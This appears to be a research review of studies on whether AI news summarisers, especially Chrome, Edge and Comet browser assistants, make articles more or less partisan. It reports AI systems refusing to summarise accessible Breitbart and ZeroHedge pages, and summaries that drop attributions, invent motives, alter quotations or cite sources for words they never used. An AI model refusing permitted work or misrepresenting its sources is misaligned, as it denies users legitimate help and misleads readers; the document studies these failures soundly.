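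The main weakness is that Vijay and colleagues compare the summaries only with one another, not with the source. If most of the articles about guns gave more space to the case for stricter laws, a faithful summary would do the same. It would then resemble the pro-Democratic version, and *P* would be negative even though the summariser had not changed the balance.

The index also depends on how strongly the model slants its summaries when it takes a side. Suppose its default summaries score 0, its pro-Democratic ones −1 and its pro-Republican ones +2. The pro-Republican summaries will be easier to tell from the default ones, so the index will show a Democratic bias even though the default summaries are neutral.

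Length may also have helped the Republican classifier with LLaMA-7B, whose pro-Republican summaries were on average 15 words longer than its default ones, while its pro-Democratic summaries were only 10 words longer. Length can't explain the result for PaLM 2, because its pro-Democratic summaries differed more in length from the default than its pro-Republican ones did.

In a short version of the paper published in 2025, Vijay and colleagues illustrate their concern with a story about hoax calls reporting school shootings in New Mexico. According to the default summary, the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control and stricter gun laws". The pro-Democratic summary was nearly identical, but it began one sentence with "As a democrat newspaper" where the default had "As a society".

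If the article only reported the hoaxes, this is a clear case of introduction, since nobody had fired a gun. If the article quoted a politician who made that argument, the model dropped the attribution and presented the opinion as its own. Either would be a serious fault, but telling them apart requires the article, which the index doesn't use.

Vijay and colleagues also report that the models shared much of their partisan vocabulary. They listed the 20 words most typical of each model's summaries for each party and found an average overlap of 55% for the Democratic lists and 52% for the Republican ones. Those averages include each model's perfect overlap with itself, and without it they fall to about 41% and 37%.

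### Changes in sentiment

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reported that models changed the framing of the original text in 21.86% of summaries. They defined framing as sentiment and used GPT-4o-mini to label each text positive, negative or neutral. The figure averages results from 1,000 CNN and NPR news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics.

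For the product reviews, three of the four models changed the sentiment in 14.5% to 16% of summaries. The fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%, mostly by making positive reviews neutral. For the interviews, which matter more here, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%. Grouping those changes by direction gives this:

| Model | Away from neutral | Towards neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.5% | 13.1% |
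| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.9% | 15.5% |

Hardly any summaries switched between positive and negative. Most changes were between negative and neutral, and summaries from all four models moved towards neutral somewhat more often than away from it.

For the first three models, the counts in the two directions are close enough that the judge's random errors, which fall about equally on both sides, could explain them. With 1,000 interviews, only Phi-3-mini's gap, 155 summaries against 99, is too large to be chance. Some of the other changes were surely real, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

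Sentiment is also a poor guide to slant, because an interview about a flood can be negative without favouring a party.

Alessa and colleagues also found that 4% to 6% of the interview summaries resembled the first third of the interview markedly more than the middle, which would disadvantage a guest who spoke later.

### One-sentence summaries and headlines

According to *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), major newsrooms have begun using language models to write or suggest headlines, and people often read a headline without the article. A headline has room for only one or two facts, so the choice of facts matters even more than in a longer summary.

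Pastorino and Moosavi gathered 15,499 BBC article summaries generated by 27 systems, from GPT-2 and BART to GPT-4 and Claude. They asked whether models frame the news more often than the people who wrote the original one-sentence summaries, which are close to headlines.

Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and a human expert labelled 320 of the summaries as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and considered 16.3% of the summaries with a "not framed" verdict to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the totals. If the models call 60% of a set of summaries framed, the corrected rate is

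0.60 × 77.8% + 0.40 × 16.3% ≈ 53%

That is about the rate reported for human summaries of political news, the highest for any topic. Nearly all of the larger models exceeded the human rate. In health and science, people framed only 31% of their summaries, and many of the larger models exceeded that too.

Smaller models often scored below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation. Models trained further on this BBC collection produced fewer framed summaries than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points, probably because they had learned the plain style of the human examples.

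The comparison with people is informative but has some weak points. The correction is based on 320 summaries, all written by models. If the voting models make different mistakes on human writing, the human rate of 53% is wrong. Length may also contribute to the difference, because a longer text has more room for judgement than the single sentence that the human writers produced. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, although the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19).

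More importantly for partisanship, a "framed" label doesn't show which political side a summary favors, and the study doesn't compare the summaries with their articles. If an article is strongly framed, a faithful summary will be too, and the model will look biased next to a human summary that leaves the framing out.

### From a summary to a full article

In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had models write articles from summaries. They chose 2,100 human-written news articles, 300 on each of seven topics: politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and, as a control, sport. Each article came with a short summary by a journalist or editor. They gave nine models only these summaries and asked each model for three 250-word articles per summary, one with no political instruction, one as left-wing news and one as right-wing news. This produced 56,700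 articles.

To measure slant, a classifier estimated the probability that an article was right-wing and the probability that it was left-wing. The difference is the article's political alignment, *PA*, and the shift is the change between the human article and the generated one:

*PA* = *P*(right) − *P*(left)

Shift = *PA*(generated) − *PA*(human)

Suppose the classifier gives a human-written article a 40% chance of being right-wing and a 30% chance of being left-wing, so the article's alignment is +0.1. If the generated article gets 25% and 45%, its alignment is −0.2, so the shift is −0.3, a move to the left.

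Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers, one that tended to err to the left and one that tended to err to the right, and averaged their results. They then repeated the analysis with five language models as judges and found the same general pattern.

The clearest difference was between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. With no political instruction, most instruction-tuned models moved to the left, with GPT-4 moving furthest, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. The base models leaned only slightly left. Gemma Instruct, which is instruction-tuned, stayed mostly neutral whatever the prompt. By the trained classifiers' scores, the leftward shift without an instruction was largest for articles about politics.

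Most of the tuned models moved clearly to the left when asked for left-wing news, but most moved only as far as the centre when asked for right-wing news.

The classifier mislabeling machine writing as left-wing wouldn't by itself explain the gap between base and tuned models, because both produce machine writing. But the classifier might still be responding to the polished style that tuned models share. Trhlik and Stenetorp suggest that these models take on the style of the examples used to tune them.

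These results are hard to apply to summaries. A model that expands a short summary into 250 words has to make up much of the content, which leaves plenty of room for its own assumptions, while a model that writes a summary has more material than it needs and has to choose what to keep.

The baseline is also a problem, because the researchers compared the models' articles with human articles that the models never saw. If a newspaper gave a right-wing article a neutral summary, a model that faithfully wrote a neutral article from that summary would appear to shift to the left.

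Finally, the shift is a measure of drift, so an average move to the left doesn't show whether the models amplified anything.

### The missing comparison

By the end of 2025, there was good evidence that a model's text can be politically slanted even when nobody asks it to take a side. It was also clear that fact-checking would miss much of this slant. Vijay and colleagues had found a lean to the left, and so had Trhlik and Stenetorp, using quite different methods. That agreement makes the finding more credible than either result alone.

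But the studies found shifts in different directions even for the same model. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, moved 45% of its summaries to the right and 17% to the left. In Trhlik and Stenetorp's experiment, GPT-3.5 was one of the models that moved furthest left. The two studies used different tasks and starting points. A model that pulls everything towards the centre will seem to drift right if it starts from mostly left-wing articles and left if it starts from mostly right-wing ones.

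To resolve this, researchers had to score each article and its summary on a scale that separates moderate from extreme views, and sort the results by the article's score. They also needed human summaries scored the same way. Liu and colleagues had included some, but classified them with only three labels.

Xia and colleagues observed in 2026 that audits of AI news tools had focused mainly on accuracy. Their own browser audit compared articles with their AI summaries, which earlier audits had not done, but it did not include human summaries.

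## Do the summarisers people use now make news more or less partisan?

The summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet (a browser made by the AI company Perplexity) usually produce text about as partisan as the article. When the two differ, the summary is more often the less partisan one. The main evidence is a browser audit that Xia and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers only browsers, and the three behaved quite differently.

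### How the audit worked

Xia and colleagues picked 15 American news outlets, five each from the left (including MSNBC and the *New York Times*), the centre (including Reuters and the Associated Press) and the right (including the *Wall Street Journal* and Fox News). From each outlet they randomly selected 1,000 articles with political headlines, published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened every article in every browser and requested the built-in assistant's default summary. Each request started a new conversation so that one article could not influence the summary of the next.

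Chrome's assistant sometimes produced a plausible summary even though a CAPTCHA (a test that keeps out automated visitors) had blocked the page's text. The researchers removed these cases and kept only articles for which all three browsers had returned a valid summary. They also dropped very short articles and pages with only video or audio. That left 13,777 articles with three summaries each, so every comparison between browsers uses the same articles.

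In most earlier studies, researchers sent articles to a model with their own prompt. This audit tests the finished product, including any hidden instructions that Google, Microsoft or Perplexity gives its assistant. Its results are therefore closer to what readers see, but they can't show whether a browser's behaviour comes from the model or from those instructions.

The judge model that scored the articles and summaries was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

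### How many summaries changed

GPT-5.2 rated 2,919 articles as left of centre, 2,477 as right of centre and 8,381 as neutral. Averaged over the three browsers, 28.3% of the left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% received a neutral summary.

The remaining 5.3% of neutral articles, about 1 in 19, must have received a slanted summary, yet the paper gives the rate of introduced bias as 2.6%. Both figures can be right if 2.6% is the average of two rates that add up to 5.3%, one for neutral articles whose summaries leaned left and one for those whose summaries leaned right. The paper's overall figure for softening, 30.8%, is likewise the midpoint of 28.3% and 33.3%. Averaging works for softening because left-leaning and right-leaning articles are separate groups, but both rates of introduced bias apply to the same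 neutral articles, so their average understates how often those articles gained a slant.

An average browser softened about 1,650 articles, 830 on the left and 820 on the right, and made about 440 neutral ones partisan, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Comparing the percentages instead, 30.8% and 2.6%, gives a ratio of 12 to 1, which greatly overstates the difference.

Together, these two kinds of change affected about 15% of summaries. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, more than half of the summaries changed label, even though there were only three labels. Newer models probably account for some of the improvement, but the older classifier seems to have been unreliable on short texts, so part of it may come from the change in measurement.

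### Did moderate articles become extreme?

Those counts cover neutral articles that gained a slant and slanted articles that lost some. They leave out the most literal form of amplification, in which a moderately partisan article gets a strongly partisan summary. The totals for each score help here:

| Score | Articles | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (far left) | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
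| −1 (left) | 2,904 | 2,180 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| 0 (centre) | 8,381 | 10,303 | 9,350 | 8,642 |
| +1 (right) | 2,278 | 1,262 | 2,075 | 2,329 |
| +2 (far right) | 199 | 30 | 58 | 140 |
| Average distance from the centre | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Average drift | – | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The extreme categories shrank in all three browsers. The 199 far-right articles became 30 far-right summaries in Edge, 58 in Chrome and 140 in Comet. If the browsers had often exaggerated moderately slanted articles, the extreme categories would have grown.

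Some summaries could still have been more extreme than their articles even though the total fell, but there cannot have been many. The three browsers wrote 230 extreme summaries between them. Even if all of them came from moderately slanted articles, they would make up only 1.5% of the 15,546 summaries of such articles.

If only moves towards the centre count as softening, the published figures also imply that at least 60 or so extreme summaries came from milder articles. Rounding in the published percentages means that this minimum could be as low as 35. Across the three browsers, about 4,950 summaries were less slanted than their articles. About 4,480 of those were neutral, so the other 470 or so must have gone from an extreme score to a moderate one. The 214 extreme articles had 642 summaries, so at most about 170 of these stayed extreme. There were 230 extreme summaries in total, so the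 rest must have come from milder articles.

So the judge scored a summary as extreme and its source article as milder somewhere between 35 and 230 times. Its scores differed from a human annotator's on about one text in five, and errors alone could easily produce that many cases. The audit therefore offers no good evidence that these browsers make partisan articles more partisan. In about one case in 19, they did give a slant to an article that had been scored neutral.

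### Edge softened the most and Comet hardly at all

The bottom two rows of the table show the two measures from the start of this reference, calculated by treating the five scores as evenly spaced. Edge cut the average distance from the centre by 37%, Chrome by 20% and Comet by 6%. Overall, Edge's summaries shifted slightly to the left, while Chrome's and Comet's shifted very slightly to the right.

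Comet produced almost as many right-leaning summaries (2,469) as there were right-leaning articles (2,477), even though it softened 19% of those articles, or about 470. Some of these only went from far right to moderately right, but most became neutral, so a similar number of other articles must have become right-leaning when summarised. The right-leaning summaries therefore didn't always cover the same stories as the right-leaning articles.

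The ratio of 3.7 to 1 is therefore an average across very different products. The totals imply that Comet softened about 1,080 slanted articles and gave slanted summaries to between 600 and 850 neutral ones, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. For Edge the ratio was at least 5 to 1.

Xia and colleagues adjusted for the length of the articles but not the length of the summaries. If a judge misses slant somewhat more often in short texts, summaries can seem to soften slant about three times for every two times they sharpen it, even when the slant hasn't changed. That could account for much of Comet's result. It explains Edge's result poorly, because the same judge scored short summaries of the same articles from all three browsers. Unless Edge's summaries were much shorter than the others, most of the difference between Edge and Comet must come from how they summarise.

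The browsers ranked in the same order for anger. Edge reduced it in 73% of the articles that expressed any, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%. On average, only 2.3% of calm articles received an angry summary. The browsers reduced fear less often, in 21.2% of fearful articles, and added it to their summaries of 11.7% of the others.

Edge changed the slant of the news more than the other browsers did, but it was also the most accurate, so a fact-checker looking only for errors would have ranked it first. The articles fully supported 88.3% of the sentences in its average summary, compared with 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome.

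### Praise and criticism of the two parties

The judge also rated each text as favourable, neutral or critical towards Democrats, and did the same for Republicans. On this measure the browsers did not treat all articles alike:

| Article's stance | Articles | Softened, average | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Critical of Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
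| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Critical of Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

An article that praised Republicans was nearly twice as likely to lose its slant as one that criticised them. For Democrats the two rates were almost the same.

That looks like a bias against Republicans, but the numbers of articles complicate the picture. There were five times as many articles critical of Republicans as favourable to them, so the browsers still neutralised more criticism (about 950 articles) than praise (about 340). One way to see the overall effect is to subtract the number of critical texts from the number of favourable ones. Among the articles, this balance is −3,368 for Republicans and −1,384 for Democrats. The summaries improved it for both parties:

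| Improvement in the balance | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +467 | +629 | +516 |
| Democrats | +577 | +409 | +434 |

By this count, Edge helped Democrats more and the other two helped Republicans more. A person who reads many summaries would not get a harsher overall picture of Republicans than the articles gave. But a conservative columnist could still object that the browsers are more likely to tone down a column praising a Republican than one attacking a Republican.

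To find out why the rates differ, Xia and colleagues read 20 articles, five for each row of the first table, and their 60 summaries. They noticed that writers often convey praise through positive wording, selective emphasis or quotations from one side, which a summariser can easily even out. Criticism tends to be the substance of the article, so a summary has to include it. This explanation fits the Republican figures but doesn't on its own fit the Democratic ones, where praise and criticism faded equally often.

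Their second observation partly fills that gap. Articles critical of Republicans were usually about the criticism, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, where a summariser could drop it. The full dataset is consistent with this, as 27% of the articles critical of Democrats were also favourable to Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans were also favourable to Democrats.

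But this overlap is too small to explain the whole difference between 33.3% and 22.6%. For it to do so, the browsers would have to have softened the criticism in 93% of the mixed articles and only 11% of the rest. If the two groups differed by a more believable 30 percentage points, the overlap would explain about 4 of the 11 points. Xia and colleagues say only that the articles explain the asymmetry "at least partially", and 20 articles are enough to suggest a cause but too few to measure its effect.

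Another possible cause is a left-leaning model. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports on a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT leaned left 80% of the time, and Claude and Grok leaned left to varying degrees. If a similar lean shaped the summaries, the browsers should also have softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones. But Chrome softened 28% of right-leaning articles and 30% of left-leaning ones, and Comet softened 19% and 21%. For these two browsers, differences between the articles are the more likely explanation, though only a test that swaps the parties within the same article could show which explanation is right.

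### Edge and right-leaning articles

Edge is harder to excuse. It softened 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones.

Edge softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, and the difference in how extreme the articles were does not seem to fully explain this. An assistant that reacted to strong language on either side would soften the right more, because 199 right-leaning articles scored +2 and only 15 left-leaning ones scored −2. But even if Edge softened all 199 of the far-right articles, it would still have softened about 49% of the moderately right-leaning ones, well above its rate for the left.

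The topics and outlets don't explain it either. Xia and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for topic, outlet and article length, and compared each browser's odds of softening an article (the chance that it does, divided by the chance that it doesn't). Edge's odds were 1.4 times Chrome's for left-leaning articles and about seven times Chrome's for right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the three browsers' summaries of 15 articles. In one case, Comet wrote that the article argued that blaming Trump for something was misleading. Edge wrote that the article discussed *whether* Trump was responsible and argued that the criticism oversimplified the facts. Edge's summary includes the writer's argument, but first presents the conclusion as a question.

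They also found a small clue in Edge's stock opening, which usually includes the phrase "clear, concise summary". The assistant replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 3.5% of its summaries overall, including 6.6% of those of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of those of pro-Democratic ones. That is roughly 55 summaries against 14, far too few to explain the asymmetry. But the count covers all the summaries, and it suggests that the assistant more often treated pro-Republican articles as needing correction.

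The researchers' institutional subscription may have affected Edge's results. They used it to get more requests in Edge, but ran Chrome and Comet without one. If Microsoft gives subscribers a different version of its assistant, ordinary Edge users may see different summaries.

### How good are the scores?

The judge agreed with a human annotator 80% of the time on a random sample of 25 articles and their summaries. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most texts are neutral. If the sample resembled the full collection, a judge that always answered "centre" would have been right about 67% of the time.

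The F₁ score is a stricter measure. For each label, it combines how often the judge is right when it uses the label with the share of texts deserving the label that it finds. The overall score averages these results, counting rare labels as much as common ones, and runs from 0 to 1. It was only 0.47 on the five-point scale, but on the simpler three-point scales for the parties it was 0.87 for Democrats and 0.73 for Republicans.

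Rare labels probably explain much of the low score. Going by the judge's own ratings, a random sample of 25 articles has about a 70% chance of containing no far-right article and a 97% chance of containing no far-left one. The validation therefore provides very little evidence of whether the judge can tell a moderately partisan text from an extreme one. The fall from 199 far-right articles to 30 far-right summaries in Edge is large and probably real, but it depends on that distinction, which the researchers had the fewest examples to check. The finding that slanted articles often became neutral is more reliable because it depends on more common labels.

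### What the audit left out

Xia and colleagues had planned to include the right-wing sites Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped both before collecting any data because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Comet's message on Breitbart pages, for example, cited the user's or organisation's settings, although the articles were accessible. These refusals prevent the browsers from exaggerating the articles, but a reader can still paste the text into a chatbot, and the audit doesn't show how the chatbot would summarise it. With so few extreme articles in the sample, the results apply mainly to mainstream news and opinion.

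The audit covers only English-language articles and American politics. A left–right scale built on American issues might not work elsewhere, and a model may perform worse in languages where it had less training text. The companies can also change their models and hidden instructions at any time, so summaries collected in early 2026 may differ from those readers get now.

Finally, the script sent a request for a plain summary and had no history with the assistant. Real users may tell the assistant what they think, ask for a particular emphasis, or follow up with questions.

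### Other audits

Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi (2026) found something similar with chatbots in *What Stays and What Goes*, a short paper for CHI, a conference on how people use computers. They gave the chatbots news articles and wrote their own prompts. According to Xia and colleagues, the summaries were less ideologically biased than the articles, and they differed between liberal and conservative outlets. Because two teams found softening, one with its own prompts and the other with the browsers' default summaries, the result is less likely to depend on one company's hidden instructions.

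Later audits of chatbots' answers to questions have had less reassuring results. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested the effect of a user's history. In the last days before the November midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two judge models from different companies rated the answers without being told which were personalised.

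With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary and the effect is small. They don't contradict the browser audit, which used a new conversation for every article and so could not have detected such an effect. But they are a reason to test whether the same article gets a different summary for a Democrat and a Republican.

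A chatbot that answers questions also has to choose its sources. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Of 168 election answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard did not measure whether the answers were more slanted than the sites. But even a faithful summary would pass on such a site's slant, and the reader, who did not choose the site, might take it for an ordinary local paper. In the browser audit's setting, by contrast, the reader has already opened the article and can see who published it.

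## By what steps can a summary become more partisan than its source?

In the browser audit, about one in 19 neutral articles received a slanted summary. A summariser can introduce a slant by omitting, rewording or adding material.

Xia and colleagues give the most detailed count of rewordings and additions. An annotator checked 880 sentences from 90 browser summaries against their articles. The article contradicted 19 of them, and another 144 contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out:

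| Type of error | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or group credited | 11 | 40 |
| Implication overstated | – | 37 |
| Inaccurate wording | 6 | 21 |
| Accurate background added | – | 19 |
| Material from elsewhere on the page | – | 19 |
| Invented claim | 1 | 8 |
| Article's own mistake corrected | 1 | – |
| Total | 19 | 144 |

Attribution errors made up 57.9% of the contradictions, or only 11 sentences. Overstated implications made up 25.7% of the unverifiable sentences. The annotator did not record which side, if any, each error helped. Many helped neither, such as writing "Russian-speaking minorities" where the article had "Russian minorities". The table also leaves out omissions, because the annotator could check only sentences in the summary.

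### Keeping the conflict and dropping the reply

Omission alone can make a summary more partisan. The invented rent-cap article could become:

> The state senate voted 21–18 to cap rent increases at 4% a year. Republicans said the cap would discourage building, and the state budget office estimated that construction could fall by as much as 5%, though it called the figure highly uncertain.

The summary omits the Democrats' reply and the $600 saving for tenants, so it is one-sided, whereas the article leaned only mildly to the right. This is true even though every claim in the summary is accurate, the attributions and hedges are intact, and there are no loaded words.

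The audit found a similar pattern in summaries that were gloomier than their articles. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all negative. The summarisers had brought the criticism forward and dropped most of the context that tempered it, but had rarely invented anything.

One of these articles, from MSNBC, was about "DOGE dividend checks", a proposal to pay taxpayers a share of the savings from the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. The article ran to 20 paragraphs and included background, calculations and quotes from both sides. The summaries opened with short, blunt claims, such as that the checks were "almost certainly not going to happen and were never realistic". That may fairly state the article's conclusion, but readers see it without the opposing quotes.

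The researchers chose these articles because the summaries had become more negative, so the examples can't show how often that happens. A more negative summary also doesn't necessarily favour a party. In another case, the summaries of a nuanced article about a contested Democratic primary used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict", but both sides were Democrats.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. The summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately, mainly because they left out more of what other speakers had said. Misrepresentation accounted for less of the difference.

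Omission can also make a summary less partisan than its source. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), experts compared summaries written with different prompts. One complaint about the plain version was that it had dropped a politician's morally charged quotation. If that quotation was the most partisan part of the article, dropping it would move the summary closer to the centre.

### Losing and merging speakers

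Dropping an attribution can raise a summary's slant score even if the rest of the wording stays the same. The audit instructed its judge model to disregard quoted views, so if a summariser drops "the senator said", the senator's words count towards the summary's slant even though they did not count towards the article's.

For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, and asked questions a reporter might ask. One answer turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an uncontested statement about the app's dangers. Others used phrases such as "is seen as" without identifying who saw it that way. The study covered only 40 answers, and one person coded them, so it is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency.

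Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* gives a British example. ChatGPT and Copilot both described the proposed restrictions on assisted dying as "strict" and cited the BBC, but "strict" was the opinion of someone quoted in the coverage. The word helps supporters of a change in the law, who need to reassure people that it would be safe.

A summary can give a claim more authority than it had in the source by merging speakers. In one audited article about expected immigration raids, a rights advocate predicted that around 200 federal agents would begin sweeps in Chicago before dawn. Local officials said only that they expected raids in several cities. The summary attributed the whole prediction to "rights advocates and local officials", so the advocate's specific claim appeared to have official backing.

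Standard automatic scores are poor at catching such errors. Cunningham and colleagues show this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. They scored summaries of the debate with BERTScore, which measures how closely the words in two texts match in meaning. A faithful summary scored 0.79, and one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72. A legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62, so a developer who relied on this score would choose the swapped summary over the paraphrase. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the swapped summary fell to 0.50, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

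Models can also alter quotations. According to Research Live, 13% of the quotes that chatbots attributed to BBC articles were changed or not in the article. In *Fair or Framed?* (2025), seven models wrote news articles from sets of opinions and turned 33% to 38% of quotations into statements of the opposite view, despite explicit instructions not to distort them. Writing an article gives a model much more freedom than summarising one, so these figures probably overstate the risk for summaries.

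### Overstated implications, loaded words and additions

When an article implies a conclusion and leaves readers to decide whether to draw it, a summariser often states it outright. In the audit, one article reported that a list of removed books appeared to be based on keywords. The summary added that the keywords were "related to gender and diversity rather than academic merit". The article implied this, but the summary made it an explicit criticism of whoever removed the books.

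Motives are especially easy to overstate. In the TikTok study, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention. A summary in the audit said that Trump had declined to name the cities targeted for raids "due to security concerns", although the article gave no reason. The addition makes his silence look responsible, though a different invented motive could have made it look evasive.

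A single word can have the same effect. In tests by the BBC in December 2024, the Perplexity chatbot answered a question about fighting in the Middle East by saying that Iran had initially shown "restraint" and describing Israel's actions as "aggressive". It cited the BBC as its source, but Advanced Television noted that the BBC's report had used neither word. Both words are judgements, and together they favour Iran.

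Additions can slant a summary even when they are true. One browser summary of an article about Trump's criminal trial in Manhattan added a mention of proceedings in Michigan against "fake electors" who had backed him in 2020. Those proceedings were real, but they weren't in the article. This is informational bias in Fan and colleagues' sense, because an unrelated fact makes someone in the story look worse.

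Some of the details a summary adds come from the web page around the article. One summary of a report about a fire gave the location as Redwood City, which appeared only in the title of an embedded video. That addition was harmless, but a partisan outlet may surround its articles with partisan headlines, which a summary could also pick up.

### Neutral articles that took their outlet's side

When summaries of neutral articles from partisan outlets were slanted, they usually leaned the same way as the outlet. In the audit, 6% of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries, and almost none received right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones.

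The browsers were more likely to soften articles that went against their outlet's usual line. They softened 62% of right-leaning articles from left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those from centrist outlets. For left-leaning articles, the figures were 45% in right-leaning outlets and 41% in centrist ones.

Xia and colleagues offer two explanations. The outlet's name and other headlines, which are on the page, may influence the summariser. Or the articles themselves may differ, so that a "neutral" article from Fox News has a faint slant that one from Reuters lacks.

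The second explanation works even if the judge makes few errors. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 articles from right-leaning outlets lean right and the other 600 are neutral. If the judge misses one in ten right-leaning texts and makes no other mistakes, it will label 640 articles neutral, including 40 that lean right. If the summaries keep the slant of their articles, the judge will again miss one in ten and label 36 of those 40 summaries right-leaning. About 6% of the "neutral" articles will then seem to have moved right, and none will seem to have moved left, although the summariser did not change the slant of any article.

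Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving a model the same text under different outlet names. If the summary's slant changes with the name, the outlet is acting as a cue. Otherwise, the pattern must come from the articles or something else on the page.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on models unconnected to the audit. They first asked the models to label articles left, centre or right. All six main models shifted their labels towards the known leaning of the named outlet, and five did so even with invented names such as "Patriot's Chronicle". In one of the two article collections, labels shifted much more for articles that were not strongly partisan.

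The effect on summaries was far weaker. A classifier scored each summary 0 for left, 1 for centre or 2 for right, with these averages:

| Model | Left-leaning outlet named | Centrist outlet named | Right-leaning outlet named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Phi-4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

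Only Gemma's scores rise steadily as the named outlet moves from left to right. With Llama and Phi-4, naming a left-leaning outlet produced slightly more right-leaning summaries than naming a right-leaning one. The unrounded averages are all multiples of 1/90, so each probably comes from only 90 summaries. In that case, Gemma's gap of 0.07 between left and right outlets is equivalent to six summaries each shifting by one step.

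However, the wording sometimes changed with the named outlet. For an article about a speech by Barack Obama, Gemma wrote that he "cast Trump as a threat" when the named outlet was HuffPost and "painted Trump as a threat" when it was the BBC. Gemma omitted the point when the named outlet was Breitbart.

The corresponding gap in the audit was about 0.14, because neutral articles from right-leaning outlets moved right by a net 8% and those from left-leaning outlets moved left by about 6%. That is twice Gemma's gap, so the outlet's name alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, though the browsers use different models and process the whole page.

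The outlet's name may also have influenced the judge, GPT-5.2. Some of the browser summaries evidently named the outlet, since the instructions for the accuracy check included removing such references before labelling a sentence. The instructions for scoring slant had no such step. If GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to outlet names as the models Park and Kim tested, it may have scored some summaries further right because they mentioned Fox News.

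A better test would use the browsers themselves. Outlets on both sides publish identical reports from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press, so researchers could have the browsers summarize the same report on several sites, then mask the outlet names and score the summaries.

### Shifts by topic

On some topics, the summaries moved in one direction whatever the article's slant. The shift to the left was clear for three:

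| Topic | Neutral articles that moved left | Neutral articles that moved right | Left-leaning articles softened | Right-leaning articles softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and diversity | 14% | 3% | 19% | 25% |
| Abortion | 10% | 4% | 29% | 36% |
| Immigration | 10% | 2% | 16% | 36% |

Summaries of articles about Israel and the Middle East, guns, religion and the economy were among those that shifted furthest right. On Israel and the Middle East, the browsers softened 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. On guns, they softened 36% and 28%.

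Xia and colleagues connect this to issue ownership, the public's tendency to associate an issue with one party or to trust that party more on it. Summaries moved left on gender and abortion, which voters associate with Democrats, and right on religion and the economy, which voters associate with Republicans. But summaries about immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, moved sharply left.

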